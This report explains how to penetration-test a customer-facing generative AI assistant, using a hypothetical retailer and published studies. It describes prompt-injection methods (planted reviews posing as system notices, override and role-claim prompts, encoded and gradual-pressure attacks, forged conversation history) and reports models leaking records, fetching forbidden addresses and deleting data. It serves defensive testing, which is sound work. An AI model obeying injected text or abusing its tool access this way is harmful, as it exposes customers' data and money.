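# Penetration testing of generative AI deployments

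## What a customer-facing AI system consists of and what a penetration test examines

Penetration testing of a generative AI deployment means attacking an application built around a language model, with the owner's permission, to find out what a hostile person could make it do. The testers then report their findings in a form that the owner's staff can reproduce. Testers long ago developed this method for networks and websites, and they now also apply it to the customer-facing assistants that companies connect to order systems, customer records, mailboxes and help pages.

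A deployment is the whole running application, which consists of the model, prompts, data sources, tools, interface and logs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also counts the human operators as part of the system.

A retailer might have a support assistant in a chat box on its website. The assistant can search the help pages, look up an order, change a delivery address and issue a refund. Customers can leave reviews at the bottom of the help pages, and the search returns these along with the rest of the page.

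### One message, from the browser to the log

A signed-in customer types "Where is order 5121?" The customer can put any text in this message. The browser sends it to the application server, which is the retailer's own program, along with a session cookie that identifies the customer.

The application server then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads when it produces a reply. The system prompt comes first. It contains the developer's instructions, such as to answer only questions about the shop or to refund nothing above a certain sum, and the customer normally does not see it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the software also inserts descriptions of the tools into the system message, where they take up room. The conversation so far and some passages from the help pages follow. Fetching passages from a document store and adding them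 to the context is known as retrieval, or RAG (retrieval-augmented generation).

The text in the model's context window has several authors. The developers wrote the system prompt and the customer wrote the question, but a retrieved passage may come from a stranger who posted a review. Much of the text is hidden context, meaning anything in the window that the customer is not meant to see, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool results, stored memory and other records.

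The model reads all of this and produces more text. To find the order, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the order lookup and the number 5121. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application extracts the arguments, runs the lookup, and sends the model a new request containing the conversation and the result. If the model responds with another tool call, the application repeats these steps. If it responds in plain prose, that becomes the reply. Suppliers run a few tools, such as web search, on their own servers, but a shop's order lookup is the shop's code. Aalto University's course text *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* calls the gap between request and execution the execution boundary, where the application has to parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether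 the call should run at all.

Behind that boundary, the order system grants access based on a credential, not on which customer is typing. A credential is a secret, such as a password or access key, that proves who is calling. In the simplest arrangement, the credential belongs to the assistant and gives access to every order in the shop. Unless a developer has added a check, nothing so far has established that order 5121 belongs to the person who asked about it. With this check, called object-level authorisation, the server confirms that the requester may access that particular record.

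The result, including the name, address and list of purchases, enters the model's context. The model writes a reply, which the browser displays, while the application writes a log. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls can reveal them early. Such a log also stores a second copy of any private data that passed through the system.

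### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of problem at the execution boundary a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

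Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The output routine was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong only when someone else widened the compiler's permissions. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. The underlying fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

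A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks it. The support assistant closely fits this description. For example, a customer might ask about order 5122, which belongs to a neighbour. The customer's own account can't open the order, but the assistant's credential can. The tool call includes the order number, which corresponds to the file name, but doesn't identify who made the request.

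OpenAI's guide includes something like Hardy's remedy as a tip for making tools work well. If the application already knows the order, the developer should remove the order number from the refund tool's parameters and let ordinary code supply it, so that the model cannot fill in the wrong one.

David C thinks the analogy holds up to a point. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much damage through the model as with direct access to its tools. The article also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.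 Applying this rule strictly would remove the retailer's assistant's access to its refund tool whenever a stranger's review was in the context.

The pessimism is about the model, but the order system is a separate program. With object-level authorisation in place, it blocks access to the neighbour's order whatever the model writes. Hostile text could still cause the model to misuse the authority the customer does have, for example by redirecting that customer's own parcel.

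### Where the weaknesses sit

This layout creates three weaknesses: the assistant's tools can access more than the customer is allowed to, sensitive data in its context can leak, and hostile text can steer the model. Security people call this last weakness prompt injection. It is direct when the user types the hostile text and indirect when the model reads it somewhere else, such as in a review, an email or a web page. The rows of the table follow the path of the customer's message from top to bottom.

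| Point on the path | Who controls the text | Whose authority is in use | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to application server | The customer | The customer's login | The customer types hostile text |
| Assembled context | Developers, the customer, and the authors of retrieved pages and reviews | The application's access to the document store | Hostile text arrives by retrieval; the application adds data the customer should not see |
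| Model and tool call | The model, influenced by everything in the context | None until the application runs the call | Hostile text changes which tool the model names, or the arguments |
| Backend | The retailer, though customers filled in some of the fields | The assistant's credential | The tool opens or alters a record beyond the customer's rights |
| Reply | The model | The customer's browser session | Hidden context appears on the screen |
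| Log | Everyone above | Whoever may read the logs | Private data reaches staff or suppliers with no need of it |

An attacker can combine these weaknesses. For example, the attacker posts a review containing text that the model treats as an instruction. When another customer asks a harmless question, the search adds the review to the context, and the model calls the order lookup with order numbers the attacker chose. The over-permitted credential allows access to those orders, and the model includes their contents in its reply.

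Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, carried out a full chain of this kind. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant with one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. An administrative interface on the same machine accepts requests only from that machine, so the assistant can reach it but an outsider cannot. The researchers planted a review that posed as a system notice and claimed that an internal address was now permitted. When an ordinary user asked what people thought of the concert, the assistant fetched the reviews and then the internal user records. Its reply described the pyrotechnics and then gave people's home addresses and phone numbers.

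The system prompt in that run listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, still fetched the forbidden address in all ten trials, while six other models never did. Without the list, Llama had failed six times and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times, so the added instructions seem to have protected GPT-oss but not Llama, and may have made Llama worse. However, the ten trials ran one after another in a single conversation, which makes them weaker evidence than ten fresh attempts. The researchers also deliberately left out every safeguard in the application's code, so their result shows that the chain works but not how many real shops are exposed to it. In the demonstration, the records went to an innocent user, so an attacker would need another way to get them out, unless the goal was only to delete accounts.

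### What separates a penetration test from its neighbours

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists seven definitions of *penetration testing*. In one, testers attack either individual components "or the application as a whole". Another, from NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, adds that most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals, and management approves them. During discovery, testers gather information and compare it with known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the vulnerabilities they suspect, and often return to discovery with what they have learned.

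A vulnerability scan is cheaper and shallower than a penetration test. The scanner compares a system's versions and responses with a database of known flaws and lists the matches, many of them false alarms. NIST calls these flaws surface vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that exist in isolation, and warns that several low-risk ones can combine into a serious one without the scanner detecting it. On the retailer's site, a scan might well report an outdated web server, but the scanner has no signature for a refund tool that accepts other people's order numbers, because that flaw exists only in this shop's code.

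A model safety evaluation gives a model a set of prompts and scores the answers, typically so that people can compare models. AI red teaming is more open-ended, with people attacking a system without a fixed list of questions. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) include this difference among their eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. They also distinguish security impacts from harmful content, which is the focus of much AI red teaming. A content red team would report that the retailer's assistant can be coaxed into writing abuse. A penetration tester would try to obtain the neighbour's address or a refund nobody was owed, although the coaxing may look much the same.

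The term "AI red teaming" has no settled meaning, so a company that orders it could get a test of the model alone or a test of the application around it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and overlooks interactions between models, users and their surroundings. Commercial penetration tests can reach further into the application. *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help* (Rey, 2025) describes the approach of the testing firm Schellman. The testers try to extract the system prompt, the data sources and other users' data. They check whether the web page displays the model's output safely. They also list every function the model can call, with its intended access level, and then try to exceed that level. Rey will also test for harmful or misleading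 answers, but ranks them by industry, since a wrong answer matters more from a medical assistant than from a general chatbot.

Penetration testing of AI systems can be confused with the use of AI in penetration testing because the terms are similar. In this report, the AI is part of the target, whatever tools the tester uses. Penetration testers now use language models as tools, and *Beyond Automation* (2026), which surveyed 167 people, found the practice widespread, with humans still commonly stepping in and verifying the results.

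### Why testing the model alone is not enough

In the second part of the TicketOracle experiment, the researchers kept the application fixed and swapped the model. They typed their requests directly into the chat, and the system prompt contained no protective instructions. They made ten attempts at each of four goals. The table gives the successes for three of those goals.

| Model | Probe for internal services | Read private user records | Delete or change data |
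|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of model therefore matters a good deal. But a tester who had tried only the first goal would have cleared Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which then deleted data every time. The two models with no failures were connected to the same vulnerable system as the others, so a retailer that changed model supplier would still have the vulnerability. The tests used the versions available in April 2026, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to refine their prompts against the models that refused.

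Some flaws don't depend on the model misbehaving. The same paper recounts a published case in which a shop's public chatbot took an order number from the chat and looked it up without checking who was asking. An outsider politely requested the contact details for an order and got another customer's email address. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so the outsider could go on to the next one. No safety evaluation would count this against the model, since answering questions about orders was its job. Kumar and colleagues report a case in which the model played no part, where an outdated video-processing component in a generative AI application exposed internal resources.

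Laboratory tests of a model can also overstate the risk of a deployment. A model that follows instructions in every hostile review it reads would do badly in such tests, but it couldn't issue refunds or disclose orders in an assistant that can only search public help pages.

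## Setting up the test: attackers, scope, accounts and planted data

A penetration test of the whole deployment starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, what they control and what they want. The threat model determines whether a reply counts as a finding. For example, showing a customer's address in the chat is normal service when that customer is signed in and reading it, but a leak when the reader is a stranger.

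### Four attackers

An anonymous visitor controls only what they type into the chat box and how often. A visitor has no orders, so the order lookup, address change and refund should be unavailable to them, and any order data in a reply is a finding. Visitors may also want to extract the system prompt or use an expensive model at the shop's expense.

A signed-in customer has a valid session and has also written parts of the retailer's records, such as the delivery note on an order, which enters the model's context whenever the lookup returns it. This attacker probably wants another customer's order details or a refund they aren't owed. The retailer should expect this attacker because anyone can open an account.

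An attacker may try to steer the assistant while another customer is signed in, without opening the chat, by posting a review on a help page that puts a little text in the document store. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, hosts the AI Exchange. The project's *AI security testing* bases the likelihood of such an attack on whether the attacker can insert the text unnoticed. Testers should therefore plant documents through the access an attacker would realistically have. At the retailer, they would post a review through the public form and let it go through moderation rather than edit the database. The Exchange also advises planting text in documents that rank low in the search, because ranking software can bring up unexpected passages.

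The last attacker is a compromised supplier. The retailer may rent its chat software from one company and its model from another, and someone who has broken into either can read the conversations that pass through it and alter what it sends back. This attacker probably wants customer data in bulk. The OWASP AI Exchange lists substituted models and tampered tools among the scenarios to try. The testers can't break into the supplier, but they can imitate the result in a test copy by replacing a tool's answer with hostile text and watching what the rest of the application accepts. They can also list everything the supplier's credentials give access to.

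### How much the testers know

Black-box testers start with what an outsider has, which here is the web page. Grey-box testers usually get accounts and some documentation as well, and white-box testers also get the source code, configuration and logs. According to NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025), grey-box testers often receive accounts for several user roles, yet still tend to overlook broken access control and flaws in business logic, which take manual effort to find. A missing check on order numbers is such a flaw, so the plan for the retailer's test should reserve time to look for it.

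A black-box test shows how far a stranger could get in the time available, but the assistant's refusals are hard to interpret. If it replies that it can't discuss order 5122, the model may have declined, which a better-worded prompt could change, or the order system may have blocked the lookup. The method in the OWASP AI Exchange avoids this ambiguity by testing the parts separately. Testers send tool calls straight to the access-control layer, without the model, and query the search index with different users' credentials. If the index returns passages that a user isn't allowed to see, it fails the test, even if the model leaves them out of its reply. Neither check is possible from the chat box, so the retailer will usually learn more from a white-box test, perhaps with a short black-box session to see how easily an outsider would find the same flaws.

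The testers should ask for the system prompt, the tool schemas, the service account's permissions, a list of retrieval sources, and the logs. The system prompt shows which rules exist only as instructions to the model, and the Exchange does not count such rules as enforced against injection. If the prompt sets a maximum refund, the testers look for the same limit in the refund service's code.

Tool schemas define each tool's name and parameters. They show which values the model can fill in, and so where it could supply somebody else's order number. The tools use the credential of a service account, which is a non-human account. If that account can delete orders, the testers can report this as a finding before they attack anything, because none of the assistant's four functions requires it. For each retrieval source, the testers need to know who can write to it and who may read it. The logs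 should show what the model read and which calls the application ran, so the testers can tell why an attack failed.

### Two customers and four canaries

Suppose the testers open two accounts at the retailer, in the names of Ann and Ben, and place a different order from each. Redfox Cybersecurity's *Testing multi tenant AI applications for data leakage* describes the same arrangement for tenants, which are separate customers who share one system. The testers need two accounts so that they can plant a marker in one and try to retrieve it from the other.

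The marker is a canary, a long random string that exists nowhere else. Language models can invent a convincing address or phone number, so an address in a reply doesn't prove a leak, but a model has practically no chance of inventing the canary. One of the OWASP AI Exchange's examples is weaker because the tester asks for a person's phone number and counts any series of digits as a hit, which at the retailer would include an order number.

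The testers put one canary in the delivery note of Ann's order and another in Ben's. They add a third to the system prompt and a fourth to a staff-only document in the store, such as the internal rules for goodwill refunds. Then they sign in as Ann and ask about her own order. Her canary should appear. If it doesn't, the lookup may be broken, and Ben's failure to see it later wouldn't show that her order is protected from him.

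| Canary | Where it appears | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's order | A reply to Ben | Ann's data reached another customer; the log shows whether through the order lookup or some other way, such as a shared cache |
| Ann's order | A lookup result in Ben's session, but not the reply | The order system released the record, and only the model's wording kept it from Ben |
| System prompt | Any customer's reply | Hidden instructions reached a customer; how much this matters depends on what else the prompt contains |
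| Staff-only document | Passages retrieved for Ben, or a reply to Ben | The search ignores the document's access list |
| Any of the four | A request to an outside server, or a log open to people with no need of it | The data left the group of people entitled to it |

If a canary (a unique string planted in the data) does not appear in the output, that is weaker evidence of safety than its appearance is of a leak. The model may paraphrase the system prompt and leave the canary out, or a guardrail may remove a canary that looks like an email address but let random strings through. Testers can therefore plant canaries in several forms, including one that looks like an email address. They must never type a canary into the chat, because the model could then repeat it from the conversation. They should also keep a list of everything they planted, so that staff don't mistake it for real data and,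 for example, ship a fake order.

Refunds need different evidence, because a model can generate text confirming a refund without calling the refund tool. The testers connect the tool to a test ledger, a copy of the refund accounts with no link to a bank. An entry against Ann's order, created from Ben's session, proves that Ben could trigger a refund on an order that wasn't his. The ledger has to apply the same checks as the live refund service, because if it approves everything, an entry shows only that the application passed on the model's request.

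### Permission and limits

The testers need written permission before they send the first message. In the UK, for example, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access programs or data on a computer without authority. The permission should name the systems, accounts, dates and methods, and a contact who can be reached by phone during the test.

The retailer can give permission for its own order system, but not for the chatbot supplier's platform or the model provider's servers. The testers have to read both companies' terms and get consent where the terms require it. A provider may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, or its abuse monitoring may suspend an account that sends hundreds of hostile messages. If the test and the shop share an account, the suspension would take the live assistant offline. If a supplier refuses consent, the testers should report what they had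 to leave out. The OWASP AI Exchange treats such gaps in coverage as findings.

Testers should do most of their work in staging, a separate copy of the application with no real customer data. However, the permissions being tested can differ between staging and the live shop. The Exchange says to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the application's normal entry point so that its filters apply. A sensible compromise is to find flaws in staging, then briefly confirm them on the live site using only Ann's and Ben's orders. Even then, a flawed lookup may return a stranger's record, which could count as a personal data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Testers should therefore never try random order numbers in production.

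Every message to the model costs money, and an attack that sends the assistant into a loop of tool calls can cost far more. A separate account with a spending cap limits the bill without affecting the shop.

The parties should also agree on stop rules. The testers stop if a real customer's data appears, if a refund reaches a real bank account, if the live service slows down, or if they find signs of an earlier break-in. They then call the retailer's contact and keep only the data they need to prove the finding. For a real customer's record, they might keep the time and the order number but not the address.

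### The OWASP procedures

The OWASP AI Exchange sets out eight general steps. Testers define the objectives and scope, study the system, identify threats, write attack scenarios, run them, assess the risks, plan repairs and retest after the repairs are made. The guidance doesn't cover conventional penetration testing, which is described in other manuals, but it calls for combining that with AI testing because an assistant's tool server can also have ordinary web flaws.

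The procedure for prompt injection is more detailed and has nine steps. The testers first collect known attacks, leaving out any whose success the retailer would accept. They tailor the rest to the shop and pair each one with a way to detect success, such as searching for Ann's canary or checking the test ledger. For attacks that trigger actions, the Exchange considers checking the affected system more effective than scanning the model's reply. If the assistant reads outside text, in this case the reviews, the testers also put attacks there. They then reword or re-encode the attacks to get past filters and run the set several times, because a model's answers vary. They judge the harm from each successful attack, decide with the retailer whether the risk is acceptable, and repeat the exercise regularly, at least before each deployment.

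OWASP also publishes a catalogue of tests, the *AI Testing Guide*, and released version 1 on 26 November 2025. OWASP's repository lists 32 tests, 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. About a dozen suit the retailer's penetration test, including those for direct and indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, prompt disclosure, limits on what an agent may do, and resource exhaustion. Many of the others cover topics such as bias, hallucination and explainability, because OWASP aims to test trustworthiness in general, not only security. A retailer that orders "an OWASP AI test" should therefore specify which tests it wants.

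### What standards and EU law require in late 2026

ETSI, a European standards body, published its security baseline for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In December 2025 it published the successor, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The standard is not a law, but a customer or insurer could write it into a contract.

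The standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A company shall test an AI system before deploying it, and should use independent testers with relevant skills. It shall also give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, log system and user actions, carry out due diligence on outside providers, and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. This kind of reporting channel was at issue when Eurostar and the researchers who had found flaws in its chatbot disagreed over disclosure. ETSI recommends repeating security testing after a major update, treating the updated model as a new one.

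The EU's AI Act is law, but much of it does not yet apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. Mondaq's examples of these uses include employment, education and credit assessment. An assistant that looks up orders doesn't resemble any of these, but one that decides which customers may pay in instalments might.

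Some duties already apply to the retailer's assistant. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates this rule from 2 August 2026. The testers can check whether the notice appears and whether hostile text can make the assistant pose as a human member of staff. Providers must also mark AI-generated output. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for generative systems already on the market before August, so that grace period has just ended. The Act places some duties on the provider and others on the deployer, and ETSI points out that a company can be both. The amended Act also requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

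None of these duties requires a penetration test. Article 32 of the GDPR comes closer, because it requires companies that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. It applies to the retailer, whose assistant handles names, addresses and purchases. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so the retailer has to decide whether a penetration test is appropriate.

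## Hostile instructions typed by the user

Suppose the retailer's system prompt tells the assistant to refund no more than £50 without involving a member of staff. A customer who wants £500 can try typing something that makes the model ignore this rule. This attack, called direct prompt injection, takes no technical skill and can work because of how a language model receives text.

### One sequence of tokens

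Before a model processes its context, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them in a single sequence. This sequence includes the system prompt, the customer's question and the results of order lookups. The software puts markers around each part to identify its role, usually system, user, assistant or tool. Customers can't normally insert these markers. But the markers are just more tokens, and the model gives extra weight to system text only because its training rewarded it for doing so.

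Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role markers matter inside models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then wrapped real users' messages in the tool marker, as if the messages had come back from a lookup. The phrasing of the messages outweighed the marker. In all four models tested, the classifier still rated the messages as mostly "user", with an average probability of 76 to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%.

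Introducing a command with a plain statement that it came from the user had a similar effect, moving the command's internal representation towards "user". In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text.

The same method offers an explanation for why long system prompts become less effective. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less the model represented it as system text, and adding more system markers didn't help. A tester who has the retailer's system prompt might therefore start by testing the rules near its end. The four models were open and had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

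### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and early websites often built a query by pasting a customer's text into the middle of a command. A customer who typed a fragment of SQL into an order search could make the database run it. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command, with a gap in it, separately from the customer's text, so the database never runs that text as a command.

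In the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) article of December 2025, David C argues that this remedy has no equivalent for language models. A database can keep commands and values apart because it does different things with them. A model only predicts the next token, so a developer can't put the customer's text anywhere that guarantees the model will treat it only as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

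The article also warns against filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. David C is worried partly because of the history of SQL injection. People described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. Specialists' opinions haven't changed much since the article appeared. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

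### Training models to rank instructions

Model suppliers have tried to get models to give more weight to the markers. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source, and trained a model to follow it. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI reserves the system level for itself, so the retailer's rules count as developer instructions.

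Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from system. At each step the set of allowed replies is:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model should answer in French if a customer asks it to, because a reply in French can stay within the £50 limit. It should disregard a customer's demand for a promise of £500, because no reply can satisfy both the demand and the limit.

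To train this behaviour, the OpenAI researchers wrote simple tasks in which a trusted role sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the reply follows it. A second model attacked the model in training and revised the messages that failed. Some tasks contained a harmless request worded to look forbidden, and refusing it counted as a failure. Without these tasks, the model refused far too often.

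The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025. Across 16 tests, its average score for following the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also hired 127 people to attack it, offered them cash bounties for success, and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second model also checked each reply, the figure fell to 7.1%. The training slightly reduced general quality. For example, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 71% to 66%.

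This is a large improvement, but people still broke the trained model's rules on about one task in nine, after an average of 52 attempts per task. A parameterised query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection however many times an attacker tries. The result also depended on the attacker. On one of OpenAI's fixed sets of injection attacks, training raised the model's score from 44% to 100%. But when the researchers trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

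Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks they have seen, rather than by working out who wrote the text. The gains in *IH-Challenge* extended to kinds of attack absent from training, which counts somewhat against this, though Guo and colleagues didn't examine the model's internal activity. Other models may follow the ranking less well. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a claim of expertise can override the ranking in deployed models.

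### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That year, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a workshop paper that systematically described direct prompt injection, including attempts to extract the system prompt.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its supplier's own rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by the parties involved. Jailbreaking involves the model's supplier and a hostile user. Prompt injection also involves the developer who built the application, whose instructions the attacker wants the model to abandon. The request itself may break none of the supplier's rules. For example, a retailer whose application uses an OpenAI model objects to it writing about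 £500 refunds, although OpenAI does not.

A supplier's safety scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the assistant will keep to the £50 limit. The techniques do overlap, since a user may imitate a system message for either purpose.

### Four kinds of test

The tester signs in to the staging copy as Ann, who has an £80 order, and first asks politely for a full refund. The assistant should decline and offer to fetch a member of staff. Without this baseline, the tester couldn't tell whether a later attack had succeeded or the assistant had never applied the refund limit.

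After each attack, the tester checks the log for a refund call by the model for more than £50, and the test ledger for the refund itself. If the call is in the log but the refund is not in the ledger, the model followed the hostile instruction and the refund service blocked the payment. If the refund is in the ledger, the limit existed only in the system prompt.

In an *override* attack, the user tells the model that its earlier instructions have expired or been replaced. This is the best-known kind of attack, and models have had a lot of training against it. In a small side experiment, Kaya and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore its instructions was the least effective of three styles they tried, so a failed override is a poor reason to stop testing.

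A *role claim* concerns who is speaking. The customer may claim to be a shop manager or a developer running a test, or paste in text formatted like a system message. The session identifies her to the shop's server as Ann, but the model may receive only what she types. The deployment is missing an identity check outside the model. If managers can approve larger refunds, the refund service should require a manager's login.

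*Encoding* hides a request from a filter while leaving it readable to the model. The tester might use a cipher, odd spellings or another language. If the assistant refuses the plain request but accepts the encoded one, the shop probably relies on a filter that matches phrases. A few attempts in less common languages are also worthwhile. Kaya and colleagues found website chatbots in 93 languages, and they cite research showing that models comply more readily with malicious requests in languages with little training data.

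*Gradual pressure* spreads the attack over many messages. The customer begins with a genuine complaint, gets the assistant to agree that the service was poor, asks in general terms when exceptions are fair, and only then asks for one. A filter that examines one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. The assistant's sympathetic replies also become part of the context and make the next concession more likely. The tester should start each attempt in a new conversation and record the message at which the model complied, so that developers know how much of the conversation a filter would need to examine.

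### Forged conversation history

Gradual pressure takes time because the attacker has to get the model to make each concession. Some websites also let the attacker write the model's side of the conversation.

A language model has no memory between requests, so another program has to store the conversation and supply it each time. The website's server or the model's supplier can do this, or the customer's browser can store the conversation and send all of it back with each new message. If the browser does it, the customer can use freely available tools to edit the conversation before it leaves the computer. Unless the server checks what arrives, the customer can insert a message in which the assistant confirms that a manager has approved £500, and then ask the model to go ahead. The customer may even be able to add a message with the system label.

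An attacker who chooses the label on a message defeats the training described above, because a model that has learned to rank instructions by their label gives the most weight to system text. Kaya and colleagues point out that the change can be as small as one token, from "user" to "system".

Researchers studied 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that small companies add to their websites, which were in use on more than 10,000 public sites. Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of those sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking whether it had been altered. Seven of the eight allowed forged system and assistant messages, and the other allowed only forged assistant messages. Forging messages made attacks three to eight times as effective at producing unintended behaviour, such as writing computer code for a stranger at the site owner's expense.

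The researchers tested part of this on 300 live websites, chosen at random from those using the most popular plugin, by trying to obtain the system prompt. Asking for it worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. The researchers had no copies of the real prompts for comparison, so they checked the replies by hand and counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained at least three sentences that looked like developer instructions.

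The laboratory tests covered 11 commercial models with three system prompts. The basic prompt gave the chatbot a sales role with no strict limits. The hardened prompt forbade unrelated tasks, and the specific prompt also explicitly forbade programming. In task hijacking, the attacker wanted the chatbot to write a program. In tool hijacking, the chatbot had a tool for sending notifications to one channel of a company's internal chat, and the attacker wanted it to send a link of the attacker's choice to a channel that all staff could read. The table gives the average number of successes in ten attempts. The system column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others did not accept an extra system message.

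| Attack | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task hijacking | Basic | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Task hijacking | Hardened | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Task hijacking | Hardened, names programming | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Tool hijacking | Basic | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Tool hijacking | Hardened | 4.0 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Tool hijacking | Hardened, names programming | 6.0 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

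Most of the reduction in task hijacking came from keeping customers to the user role, and the rest came from a firmer system prompt. The hardened prompts did not reduce tool hijacking, and with forged messages its success rate went up. Kaya and colleagues conclude that rules about the chatbot's job do little to protect the separate instructions for its tools. When they had a language model rewrite the tool instructions with explicit rules against misuse, success fell by 40 to 75%, but the conference's reviewers noted that it was unclear how well this would hold up against attackers who adapt. A prompt that keeps the retailer's assistant on the subject of shopping could therefore leave the refund tool about as exposed as before.

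The average for ordinary user messages was 3.7 failures in ten attempts, but the models differed sharply. All three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed every time, while the other seven failed at most twice. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. A tester should still measure tool hijacking on the retailer's actual model rather than assume a rate near the average.

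A retailer using one of these plugins would have had trouble noticing an attack, because none of the affected plugins showed the forged messages in the site owner's dashboard. A tester should also inspect the traffic between browser and server. One plugin, for instance, sent the site owner's OpenAI access key to every visitor's browser. Most of the plugins could copy customers' reviews from the website into the model's context.

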